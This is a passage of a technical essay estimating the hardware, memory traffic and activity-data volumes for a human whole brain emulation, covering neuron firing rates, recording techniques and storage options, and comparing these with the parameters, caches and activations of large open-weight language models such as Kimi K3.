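This gap between the speed of calculating and the speed of fetching data has been widening for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processor speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan does about 42,400 times as many calculations per second as NEC's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

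Event-driven simulation avoids most of the traffic. Between spikes, nothing unpredictable happens at a Tsodyks–Markram synapse. Its resources recover along a known curve, so the program can ignore the synapse until the next spike and then calculate where it should be. If x is the fraction of the pool that was left after the last spike, then after a further time Δ it is

1 − (1 − x) × e^(−Δ/τ)

where τ now sets the speed of recovery. Suppose half the pool was left, τ is 0.8 seconds, and the next spike comes a second later. The pool is then 1 − 0.5 × e^(−1.25) = 0.86 full. This one calculation replaces 10,000 small steps. By the LessWrong post's count, a synapse needs about 80,000 arithmetic operations per second if the program updates it at every step, but only about 100 for each spike.

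At one spike per second, with 64 bytes moved each time (enough to read and rewrite a synapse with its learning variables), the traffic is

170 × 10^12 × 64 = 1.1 × 10^16 bytes per second, or 11 PB/s.

That is 2,500 times less than 27 EB/s. The actual saving is larger, because 27 EB/s counts only reads and assumes smaller synapses. When both figures use the same assumptions, the ratio is 10,000, which is the number of steps between spikes.

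Sandberg and Bostrom concluded instead that the two methods would be about equally fast, because even their conventional method leaves synapses alone between spikes and updates only the neurons at every step. That requires 10,000 updates per neuron per second. Their event-driven method updates a neuron whenever a spike reaches it, which also comes to 10,000 updates per second under their assumption of 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike per second. With the reference average of 2,000 synapses, the event-driven method would need a fifth as many. Most of the benefit therefore comes from skipping idle synapses, which a program can do while still updating its neurons at every step.

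A human brain emulation would probably have to update its neurons at regular time steps rather than only when events such as spikes occur. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are difficult to simulate by events because their voltages and channels change continuously. They also warn that in a dense network with many spikes, tracking the events could use up much of the computation saved. Some experimental hardware is entirely event-driven, such as Intel's Hala Point system, which has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 1,300 of these systems would be needed to hold the synapses of a human brain.

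### Chips and running cost

The table shows how many H100s it would take to meet each requirement at the speed of a real brain, based on 80 GB of memory and 67 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H100 can calculate much faster on the large grids of numbers that language models use, but the arithmetic in a brain simulation is too scattered to benefit.

| Requirement | Amount | H100s needed |
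|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, updating everything | 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second | 209,000 |
| Memory traffic, updating everything | 27 EB/s | 9 million |
| Arithmetic, event-driven synapses | 3.2 × 10^17 operations per second | 4,800 |
| Memory traffic, event-driven synapses | 11 PB/s | 3,600 |
| Memory capacity, without learning | 2.7 PB | 34,000 |
| Memory capacity, with learning | 5.4 PB | 68,000 |

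Event-driven simulation greatly reduces arithmetic and traffic but not the memory required, because the program must store idle synapses as well as busy ones. It can't move the idle ones to disk either, because each synapse receives an average of one spike per second. Memory needs therefore determine the size of the machine, and most of its processors' arithmetic capacity would go unused.

The figure of 3,600 chips for event-driven traffic assumes that the chips read memory at top speed. Spikes arrive at synapses scattered across memory, and chips read scattered data at perhaps 10% to 30% of that speed, which raises the number to between 12,000 and 36,000. That is still no more than memory capacity requires. But if neurons fired three times a second on average, which the post calls a cautious assumption, traffic could require as many as 109,000 chips and would become the main constraint.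 If each neuron were modeled with 300 compartments, the arithmetic for the neurons alone would also need well over 100,000 chips.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a headline estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per emulation, fewer than in the last row of the table. Part of the difference comes from using 16-bit numbers for the state variables, which reduces the memory to about 3.5 PB, or roughly 40,000 chips. The paper adds that the learning variables might need to stay at 32 bits, because they build up from many tiny changes that a shorter number would round away. In that case the total is about 4.5 PB, or 56,000 chips.

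The rest of the difference comes from deleting synapses. The middle estimate of 20,000 chips and the low one of 10,000 both assume that an emulation could do without its weakest synapses, perhaps half of them or even 90%. The author says nobody has tested this in a realistic brain simulation. It is also an odd assumption for an emulation, because weak synapses might store some of the person's memories. About 40,000 to 56,000 chips is a more defensible estimate for a brain with all its synapses. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number of chips but not the total memory needed.

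At $2 per chip per hour, the author's estimate comes to between $20,000 and $80,000 per hour. Running the 40,000-chip version for a year would cost about $700 million.

The author also estimates that an emulation could run at up to five times the speed of a real brain. With 20,000 chips, each chip would hold 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to update them all. Each update covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so at five times normal speed a chip would have 20 microseconds per update, leaving about 9 for exchanging spikes. At ten times normal speed it would have only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough even to update the neurons. This estimate assumes that the chips work at their theoretical peak, and existing brain simulations fall far short of that.

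### Simulations at or near human scale

For two decades, people have been simulating networks with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2005, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, Eugene Izhikevich ran one with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate. By the calculations above, storing the synapses should have taken petabytes of memory, but the program generated each neuron's connections by a fixed rule whenever it needed them and then discarded them. Sandberg and Bostrom call this approach "rather ill suited for brain emulation", since a real brain's connections don't follow from a short rule, and discarded synapses can't store memories.

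The best-known recent example is by Lu and colleagues (2024), who simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip to which the H100 belongs). Each simulated second took about two minutes. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, point out that the Digital Brain, the platform behind this simulation, doesn't store information about individual synapses. Storing 170 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each would have required 194 GB on each of the 14,000 GPUs, more than twice the memory of an H100. The run shows that a large cluster can update 86 billion neurons and pass spikes between them. It is much weaker evidence that a cluster can handle a human brain's synapses, though it is sometimes taken as a sign that hardware for emulation already exists.

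Simulations that do store every synapse are much smaller. The largest of its kind in 2006 ran on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer and had 22 million neurons, with six compartments each, and 11 billion synapses. It had three state variables per synapse, like the detailed model of Zanichelli and colleagues. Each simulated second took 99 minutes, and most of the computation was for the synapses. A later simulation, run with the widely used program NEST on the JUQUEEN supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, had 520 million simpler neurons and 5.8 trillion synapses and took 28.5 minutes per simulated second. According to Golosio and colleagues, the largest test networks run with NEST on conventional processors have had about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses.

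Golosio and colleagues work on a version of NEST for GPUs. Their largest run used 1,024 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy to simulate 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about 1.5% of the synapses in a human brain. They found that peak memory at this scale depends mainly on the number of connections, which agrees with the calculations above. The neurons' own data and the recorded spikes take up a negligible amount.

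The run also provides a rough check on the number of bytes per synapse. Each GPU had 64 GB of memory and held 2.53 billion synapses, so the program had at most 25 bytes for each one, including everything it needed to route spikes between GPUs. At the same density, 170 trillion synapses would fill about 67,000 of these GPUs, which have a total of 4.3 PB of memory. This is within the calculated range of 2.7 to 5.4 PB, but the comparison is only approximate. The synapses in this network were simpler than those in the detailed model, and the researchers may have left some memory unused because they chose a density that would let the network grow to fill the whole of Leonardo.

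The simulation saved the spikes that the neurons fired, and switching off even this recording reduced the running time by about 20%. It did not record the state of every synapse at every step, which would have produced vastly more data.

Speed depends heavily on the network and the machine. Golosio and colleagues also used 32 GPUs of an older type to run a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex involved in vision. The model had 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, one seven-thousandth of the number of synapses in a human brain. Each simulated second took about 15 seconds to run.

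Leonardo's operators limit the size of runs, so the researchers used a dry run for larger networks. Four GPUs each built the share they would hold in a much bigger network, without building the rest or simulating any activity, which gave a good estimate of the memory required. From these tests, the researchers estimate that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses, and that JUPITER, a newer and larger supercomputer in Jülich, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on the scale of the human cerebral cortex.

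Some news reports present this projection as an achievement. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that the team "demonstrated" that such a network could run on JUPITER. However, the largest network actually run in the paper was on Leonardo and had a fortieth as many synapses. The memory estimate for JUPITER is probably sound because it follows from the number of connections, but speed is less certain because the dry runs sent no spikes.

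Even a full run on JUPITER would not emulate anyone's brain. In the network that Golosio and colleagues scaled up, each neuron receives 11,250 connections from neurons chosen at random, and its synapses contain no information about any person's life. The program builds the network afresh before each run from a few rules and a stream of pseudo-random numbers, so a short file can recreate all 2.59 trillion connections. A scanned brain's connections could not be generated this way, so the program would have to load them from petabytes of stored data. Golosio and colleagues list loading complete wiring diagrams as future work, along with creating and removing synapses during multi-GPU simulations.

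## Activity data per second, from recorded firing rates

The amount of data in a brain's activity depends on how often its neurons fire, and nobody has measured the average rate for a whole human brain. Rates vary widely between neurons. In mice, Zanichelli and colleagues put typical rates anywhere from less than one spike per 1,000 seconds to 50 or more per second, and *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) mentions neurons that reach 500 per second. The size of a list of spikes is proportional to the average rate, so a tenfold error in the rate causes a tenfold error in the list's estimated size.

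### Electrodes and silent neurons

For decades, researchers recorded spikes by pushing a single metal electrode slowly through the cortex until they found a neuron that was firing vigorously. This method favours highly active neurons, as *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (2022) points out, and the need to search for them suggests that they are uncommon.

Newer electrodes can stay in place and record all the spikes within range, but software then has to sort them by neuron. According to *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns Through STDP*, the software needs tens of spikes from a neuron to recognise it as a separate cell, so a neuron that fires only a few times never appears in the results. An electrode should be able to detect about a hundred neurons, but *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* reports that researchers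 usually identify fewer than ten. Silent neurons could explain much of this shortfall, though the electrode may also damage nearby cells or block their signals.

Missing the neurons that rarely fire can greatly inflate the measured average. Suppose ten neurons fire five times a second and another ninety fire once every ten seconds. A researcher who detects only the first ten will report an average of 5 spikes per second, when the true average is 0.59.

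Researchers can avoid most of this bias by touching a cell with a glass pipette, which works whether or not the cell fires. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* used this method in awake rats and found that a sound typically drove only about 5% of neurons in the auditory cortex to a high rate. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* suggests dividing many conventional estimates by about ten. Experts consulted for a 2020 report on the brain's computing power from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, tended to use averages of 1 to 10 spikes per second, but the report settled on 0.1 to 1. Some older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed 100.

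### How many spikes the brain can afford

Energy use provides a check on firing rates that doesn't depend on which neurons are recorded. Each spike lets charged atoms cross the cell membrane, and the neuron uses energy to pump them back. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) calculates that in rodents, spikes take 47% of signaling energy, the currents they cause in receiving neurons take 34%, and maintaining the resting voltage takes 13%.

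BioNumbers' *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms* makes clear that this budget assumes an average of 4 spikes per second. The budget is therefore not evidence for that rate, though people sometimes cite it as such. Zanichelli and colleagues trace the number to recordings from rats, in which the average for a population of neurons ranged from 1.5 to 4 spikes per second. Any bias in those recordings carries over to the budget.

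Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, did the calculation in the other direction, starting from the energy available and solving for the firing rate. The human cortex burns enough glucose to make 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per minute. About half of that, 1.7 × 10^21, powers the pumps. Maintaining resting voltages uses 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes. Pumping after one spike costs 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, most of them to undo the currents at the roughly 17,500 synapses that Lennie assumed for each neuron. With 19 billion cortical neurons, the average rate is

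3.9 × 10^20 / (60 × 1.9 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^9) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second.

At that rate, only one cortical neuron in 312 could fire strongly (50 times a second) at any moment, and the rest would have to be silent.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If maintaining resting voltages took 10% less energy, the estimated rate would rise by a third. When Lennie set several uncertain values at once to lower the energy needed per spike, the estimate was 0.94 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would require the cortex alone to use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

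Later measurements point to a somewhat higher rate. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025) reports that spikes use much less energy than the classic budgets assumed. But in Lennie's calculation, sending a spike through the neuron accounts for only about 39% of the spike's energy use, so even if this step used no energy, the average would stay below 0.3 spikes per second. An average of several spikes per second across the human cortex therefore seems very unlikely. The low estimates from AI Impacts and Coefficient Giving add little support, because both rely heavily on Lennie.

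### Cerebellar granule cells

The cortex has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, so the average firing rate for the whole brain depends mainly on them. They are hard to record because they are tiny, and the available measurements are inconsistent.

In *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells*, Powell, Mathy and colleagues (2015) recorded from granule cells in mice on a treadmill. While the mice sat still, the average firing rate was 0.12 spikes per second, and 62% of the 27 cells did not fire at all. In the seven cells that the researchers could follow while the mice walked, the average rose from 0.09 to 5.3 spikes per second, with many of the spikes in rapid bursts.

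Measured firing rates also depend on the recording technique. In another part of the cerebellum of awake mice, *Serial processing of kinematic signals by cerebellar circuitry during voluntary whisking* found a baseline of 0.8 spikes per second with electrodes that broke into the cell and 4.8 with electrodes that only touched it. *In Vivo Differences in Inputs and Spiking Between Neurons* describes 23 granule cells in anaesthetised mice, all silent until recording quality deteriorated. Some of the activity in other experiments might therefore come from injured cells, although anaesthesia could also explain the silence. *Model cerebellar granule cells can faithfully transmit modulated firing rate signals* lists average background rates of 3.9 and 6 spikes per second for granule cells in some areas of the cerebellum and none for those in another.

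Purkinje cells, which carry signals out of the cerebellum's outer layer, fire far more often. In resting mice they fired 93 times a second, according to *Control of voluntary and optogenetically perturbed locomotion by spike rate and timing*. But a hundred million cells firing at that rate would add only 0.1 spikes per second to the human brain's average firing rate, and the human cerebellum has fewer Purkinje cells than that.

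Weighting firing rates by neuron count, with 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, gives an average for the whole brain. The average is 0.13 spikes per second per neuron using Lennie's main estimate for the cortex and the resting rate from Powell and colleagues for the cerebellum. It is 4.4 using Lennie's high estimate and the walking rate. The high case is probably too high as a long-run average, since it assumes that every granule cell fires at the walking rate all the time. If granule cells spent a fifth of their time at the walking rate and the rest at the resting rate, and the cortex averaged 0.16, the brain would average 0.96.

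The fifth is a guess, and all the granule cell measurements come from animals. One spike per second is still a reasonable central figure, with 0.1 and 5 as the low and high cases.

### Four ways to record the activity

The simplest usable record is a list of spikes. Eight bytes are enough for each, with five for the neuron's number and three for the time step. Three bytes can count 16.8 million steps, or 28 minutes, after which the count starts again. At one spike per second, the list grows by

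86 × 10^9 × 8 = 6.9 × 10^11 bytes per second, or 0.69 TB/s.

Grouping the spikes by time step would remove the need to repeat the time and reduce this to 0.43 TB/s.

Compression can shrink the record further. To find out how far, Marblestone and colleagues divide time into bins of one millisecond, each of which either contains a spike or doesn't. If p is the probability of a spike in a bin and f is the number of bins per second, the entropy in bits per second is

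H = f × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

At one spike per second, p is 0.001 and H is 11.4 bits per neuron per second. The total for 86 billion neurons is 0.12 TB/s, less than a fifth of the spike list's data rate.

This formula assumes that neurons fire independently of each other and that each neuron's spikes are independent over time. Under those assumptions, no lossless compression can use fewer bits on average. Real neurons often fire together, so a good compressor could save bits by using the shared patterns. Unequal firing rates also reduce the number of bits needed. If a tenth of the neurons fired ten times a second and the rest never fired, the average would still be one spike per second, but the entropy would fall to 8.1 bits per neuron. But one-millisecond bins are ten times as long as the emulation's time steps, and recording the exact step of each spike would raise the original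 11.4 bits to 14.7.

Another option is to store one bit for every neuron in every millisecond, a 1 for a spike and a 0 for no spike. This takes 10.8 TB/s whatever the firing rate, and at one spike per second per neuron, 999 of every 1,000 bits are zeros. The spike list takes less space unless neurons fire more than about 16 times a second on average.

The largest of the four records contains every neuron's voltage at each of the 10,000 steps per second. At two bytes per voltage, it takes

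86 × 10^9 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.7 × 10^15 bytes per second, or 1.7 PB/s.

Five compartments per neuron would produce five times as much data, and the state of the synapses would add thousands of times more.

| Record | 0.1 spikes per second | 1 spike per second | 5 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed spikes, 1 ms bins | 0.016 TB/s | 0.12 TB/s | 0.49 TB/s |
| Spike list, 8 bytes per spike | 0.069 TB/s | 0.69 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s |
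| One bit per neuron per millisecond | 10.8 TB/s | 10.8 TB/s | 10.8 TB/s |
| Every voltage, 10,000 times a second | 1,700 TB/s | 1,700 TB/s | 1,700 TB/s |

At one spike per second, the largest record is 14,000 times the size of the smallest. The choice of what to save therefore affects the data volume much more than the uncertainty about firing rates does, which changes the size of the spike list by a factor of 50.

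### Storing a day or a year

The spike list takes up 59 PB per day. Over a year it reaches 22 EB, several times the capacity of a very large data centre. The low and high firing rates give 2.2 and 108 EB per year. Ideal compression would reduce the 22 EB to about 3.9 EB. Saving every voltage would fill the world's digital storage, as of 2025, in less than four months.

At $10 per terabyte, storing a year of the spike list would cost $217 million, not counting backups or electricity. At about $32 per terabyte, it would cost as much as running the emulation on 40,000 chips for that year, which is $700 million.

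### Recomputing instead of storing

A program that starts from the same state and receives the same input should do the same thing again. The operators could therefore save a snapshot of the emulation and a log of all later input, and discard the activity data. To study a particular minute, they would load the last snapshot before it and run the emulation forward. If the model includes random noise, they would also need to save the seeds, the starting numbers from which a program generates its pseudo-random numbers.

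The input log would take only 11 TB per day, even if the simulated senses supplied a billion bits per second. The snapshots take up most of the space, at about 2 PB each, or 5 PB if the synapses can learn. One 5 PB snapshot takes as much space as two hours of the spike list, so saving one a day instead of the spike list would cut storage by a factor of about 12. Keeping one snapshot for the year, along with the inputs, would take only about 9 PB instead of 22 EB, but looking at a moment in December would require rerunning the previous eleven months of the emulation.

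With daily snapshots, a randomly chosen moment is on average 12 hours after the last snapshot. Recomputing those 12 hours at normal speed would cost about $960,000, at the estimated $80,000 per hour for 40,000 chips. Hourly snapshots would reduce the average cost to $40,000 but take up twice as much space as the spike list. Recomputing is therefore a good way to examine a few episodes closely, but a poor way to search through everything that happened.

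The spike list also makes it easier to study a small part of the brain. The average neuron receives about 2,000 spikes per second. From those spikes and a snapshot, researchers can calculate the neuron's voltage on an ordinary computer, provided nothing else affects it, such as chemicals spreading from nearby cells. Without the list, they must rerun the whole emulation, because each neuron's input depends on other neurons, whose input depends on still others.

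Recomputing also fails if the second run differs from the first in any detail. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the format has too few digits to represent 100,000,001. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 1. When thousands of chips exchange spikes, the spikes may be added to a neuron's running total in a different order each time. This changes the voltage only slightly, but it can occasionally move a spike to the next time step, and in a chaotic network the two runs then diverge. The second run may still show plausible activity for that brain, but it no longer reproduces what happened in the first run.

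Programmers can make repeated runs match by adding numbers in a fixed order, which makes chips wait for each other, or by using whole numbers, which add up exactly in any order. They also need to give each neuron the same random numbers in every run, whichever chip it is on. A new type of chip or a software update can change the rounding, so an archive of snapshots may depend on keeping old equipment or imitating it exactly.

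Missing inputs are just as damaging. The log must include the exact time step at which each input arrived, and anything else that altered the state, such as an operator adjusting a simulated drug dose or a hardware fault flipping a bit. Researchers can detect a faulty rerun with little extra storage by saving a checksum, a short number calculated from the complete list of spikes, for every second of the original run. If the second run's checksums stop matching, they know when it went wrong, but they can't recover the lost activity.

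### What instruments can record from living brains

Neuroscientists can observe only a small part of a mammal's brain at a time, so they don't have this choice about what to save. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main methods for observing mouse brains.

| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging, widest coverage | up to 1 million | 2 |
| Calcium imaging, MICrONS | about 75,000 | 6 to 10 |
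| Voltage imaging | over 300 | 400 |
| Electrodes | hundreds to a few thousand | enough to time spikes to a millisecond |

Calcium imaging uses molecules that glow when a neuron is active, but in many neurons they respond too slowly to show each spike. Voltage imaging is fast enough but covers far fewer cells. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and from very small areas.

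Some datasets look much larger because they combine many experiments. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) covers 621,733 neurons from 699 probe recordings in 139 mice, or about 890 neurons per probe. Most pairs of these neurons were never recorded together, so the data can't show how they fired in relation to each other.

Zanichelli and colleagues compare recording methods by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of measurements per second, which they cap at 200. The widest calcium recording scores 2 million on this scale, and a complete recording of a human brain would score 17 trillion, or 8.6 million times as much. They say in their summary that recording capabilities have grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, closing the gap would take about a century. Their full report describes a hundredfold improvement since 2008,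 and at that pace it would take about 60 years.

Physical limits may stop the trend before then. Marblestone and colleagues examined what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain. They assumed a minimum of one bit per neuron per millisecond, or 75 billion bits per second for 75 million neurons. The same standard gives the 10.8 TB/s for a human brain, over a thousand times more. In practice, they expect separating spikes from noise to require about ten bits per measurement and 10,000 measurements per second, a hundred times the minimum.

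Heat is one constraint on recording inside the brain. A mouse brain can probably tolerate about 2 °C of warming for some hours, which allows the recording equipment to give off around 40 milliwatts. At the minimum data rate, that leaves about half a trillionth of a joule to detect and transmit each bit, and at the more realistic rate, a hundredth of that. Marblestone and colleagues consider their heat limit a rough and probably cautious estimate. Very short recordings could exceed the limit because the brain takes two or three minutes to warm up.

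Recording equipment placed in the brain must also avoid damaging it, and Marblestone and colleagues guess that it should displace no more than 1% of the brain's volume. At that limit, if every mouse neuron had its own sensor, each sensor and its share of the wiring would have to fit in a cube less than 4 micrometres wide. Recording from outside the brain avoids this problem, but brain tissue scatters visible light within a fraction of a millimetre, and magnetic resonance imaging is limited by the movement of water molecules and the time their signals take to fade.

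## Parameters and activations of current language models

Anyone who runs a language model can save every number it computes. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish enough of the design to calculate how many numbers there are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of Claude, GPT and Gemini, so any figures for these models are outside estimates.

### The largest open-weight models

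In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A China News Service report, *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* (刘, 2026), describes it as the largest open model in the world. Its abilities are close to those of the best closed models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Models with similar scores can still differ in size.

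Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training an earlier model, K3. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters per token, the same as K3, but replaces some of K3's attention layers with ones that need less computation. The calculations here use K3's layout because Moonshot has described it in more detail. The figures in the table come from K3's model card, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI), and from *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), a technical report on another Chinese company's models.

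| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Layers | Width | Experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | 93 | 7,168 | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | 61 | 7,168 | 6 of 384, plus 1 shared |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion (4.6%) | 43 | 4,096 | 6 of 256, plus 1 shared |

A layer's width is how many numbers it works on for each token. Open models have grown quickly. According to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), Moonshot's largest model in 2025 had a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Both counts have roughly tripled in the year since.

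### Mixture of experts

In a dense model, every parameter acts on every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. In 92 of K3's 93 layers, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, and two shared experts process every token.

Nearly all of K3's parameters are in these experts. Each routed expert takes in a compressed list of 3,584 numbers, computes 3,072 inner values, and turns them back into 3,584 numbers. This takes three grids of parameters, so one expert has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 parameters, or about 33 million. All the routed experts together have

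33 million × 896 × 92 = 2.7 trillion parameters,

or 97% of the model. The 16 that process a given token contribute only 49 billion of its 104 billion active parameters. Most of the others belong to the attention parts of the layers and the shared experts, which every token uses.

Different tokens go to different experts, so parameters that are idle for one token may be active for the next. DeepSeek trains its models to avoid using some experts much more than others. The number of active parameters determines how much computation a token needs, but understanding the whole model requires analyzing all of its parameters.

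The parameters' total size depends on their precision. 问舟 gives 5.6 TB for K3.1 Pro at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 TB at four bits. Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit parameters in its experts. That precision is close to the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues measured in rats.

### The cache of past tokens

Besides its fixed parameters, a model stores numbers that change with the text, and these are the closest thing it has to a running state. To process a new token, the model needs information about earlier ones. In "The cat sat down because it was tired", the numbers for "it" should depend on "cat". The attention part of a layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values.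 Recomputing the old keys and values for every new token would be slow, so the program keeps them in memory, in the KV cache.

Only 24 of K3's layers have a cache that grows with the text. Each stores a compressed list of 512 numbers for every token, so at two bytes per number the cache takes 24,576 bytes per token. For a million tokens, about the most K3 can handle at once, it takes 24.6 GB, which agrees with a calculation in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). *Kimi K3*, from the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, gives a slightly higher figure of 27 KB per token.

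The other 69 layers use a fixed amount of memory however long the text is. Each has 96 grids of 128 × 128 numbers, which each new token overwrites. At four bytes per number, the grids take 434 MB, which matches SGLang's figure of 54 MB on each of eight chips.

SGLang explains the update with a text that first places a man in Beijing and later says that he has moved to Shanghai. If the layer simply added each new value to its grid, a later query about the man would return a mixture of the two cities. Instead, the layer first checks what the grid already returns for that key. If the old result is r and the new value is v, the grid afterwards returns

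(1 − β) × r + β × v

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes for each token. With an old result of 1, a new value of 4 and β at 0.5, the grid returns 2.5, and with β at 1, it returns 4. Before each update, the layer also shrinks everything in the grid a little, so old contents fade. The resources in a Tsodyks–Markram synapse behave somewhat similarly, since their current level combines the effects of many past spikes and the original sequence can't be recovered from it.

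LMSYS (2026) points out that standard methods for reusing a cache fail when each token overwrites it. SGLang therefore saves read-only checkpoints of the grids and gives each request its own copy to change. The operators of an emulation would similarly save snapshots and run copies from them.

But a model's running state is far easier to recreate than a brain's, because it starts empty and is determined by the parameters and the text. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so each token takes 18 bits to identify and a text of a million tokens takes 2.3 MB. With the parameters, that text is enough to rebuild 25 GB of running state. An emulated brain has no empty starting point, so its operators would need a snapshot of about 2 PB before they could recompute anything.

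Cache size depends more on a model's design than on its number of parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* finds that K3's cache is the same size as that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, which has 80 billion parameters, and about a thirteenth as large as that of Llama 3.1 70B, a dense model with 70 billion. DeepSeek-V4 merges the cache entries of four tokens at a time in some layers and 128 in others. DeepSeek estimates that this reduces the cache to about 2% of what a common design would need, or roughly 5 GB for V4-Pro at a million tokens.

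### Activations per token

The simplest record of a model's activity keeps one list of numbers per layer for each token. Its size per token is

layers × width × bytes per number

With 60 layers, a width of 7,000 and two bytes per number, this comes to 840,000 bytes, or 0.84 MB. At 50 tokens per second, the record grows by 42 MB/s. For K3, the calculation is

93 × 7,168 × 2 = 1.33 million bytes, or 1.33 MB per token.

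Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* measured the model's speed at 77 tokens per second. At that rate, the record would grow by 103 MB/s, or 8.9 TB per day. The spike list for a human brain emulation would grow by 59 PB per day.

This record leaves out most of what happens inside the layers. Each of the 18 experts that process a token in a K3 layer computes 3,072 inner values (assuming the shared experts are the same size as the others). The attention part has 96 heads, which do separate comparisons, and each head computes a query, a key, a value and an output of 128 numbers each.

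| What is saved from K3 | Per token | At 77 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One list per layer | 1.3 MB | 0.10 GB/s |
| Inner values of the experts | 10.2 MB | 0.78 GB/s |
| Attention queries, keys, values and outputs | 9.1 MB | 0.70 GB/s |
| All of the above | 20.7 MB | 1.6 GB/s |

Saving the inner values therefore makes the record about 15 times as large. Attention weights can take far more space, because their number grows with the length of the text. In each of K3's 24 full-attention layers, 96 heads each compute one weight for every earlier token. These weights take 4.6 MB per new token after a thousand tokens and 4.6 GB after a million. At a million tokens, that is 355 GB/s, half the data rate of the brain's spike list. Saving the 434 MB of overwritten grids at every token would add 33 GB/s. Researchers would rarely need to store the attention weights or the grids, since they can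 recompute both from the smaller records.

In DeepSeek-V4, each layer works on a list of 7,168 or 4,096 numbers, but the model passes four such lists between layers and combines them to form each layer's input. For V4-Pro, one list per layer comes to 0.87 MB per token, and all four come to 3.5 MB. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), K3's layers can draw on up to nine saved lists, including the original input and summaries of earlier groups of layers. Tracing where a layer's input came from would require examining these lists as well.

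Researchers can also discard the activations and recompute them later by running the same text through the model again. DeepSeek similarly recomputes most of the values that pass between layers during training to save memory. Rounding can make repeated runs differ slightly, as in an emulation, so DeepSeek wrote software that gives bit-identical results regardless of what other requests the chips are processing.

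### Brain and model side by side

The table compares the reference brain with one running copy of K3, except in the last row, which uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro because DeepSeek has published the length of its training run. Each ratio is the brain's figure divided by the model's. The low end of each range is the smallest brain figure divided by the largest model figure, and the high end is the largest brain figure divided by the smallest model figure.

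| Quantity | Emulated brain | Language model | Ratio | Range of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed structure | 2.1 PB (1.25 to 12.5 PB) | 1.4 TB (up to 5.6 TB) | 1,500 | 200 to 9,000 |
| Running state | 2.0 PB (1.7 TB to 5 PB) | 25 GB (down to 0.43 GB) | 80,000 | 70 to 12 million |
| Activity per second | 0.69 TB (0.069 to 3.4 TB) | 0.10 GB (up to 1.6 GB) | 6,700 | 40 to 33,000 |
| Activity over a lifetime or training run | 1.7 ZB (0.17 to 8.7 ZB) | 29 EB (up to 730 EB) | 60 | 0.2 to 300 |

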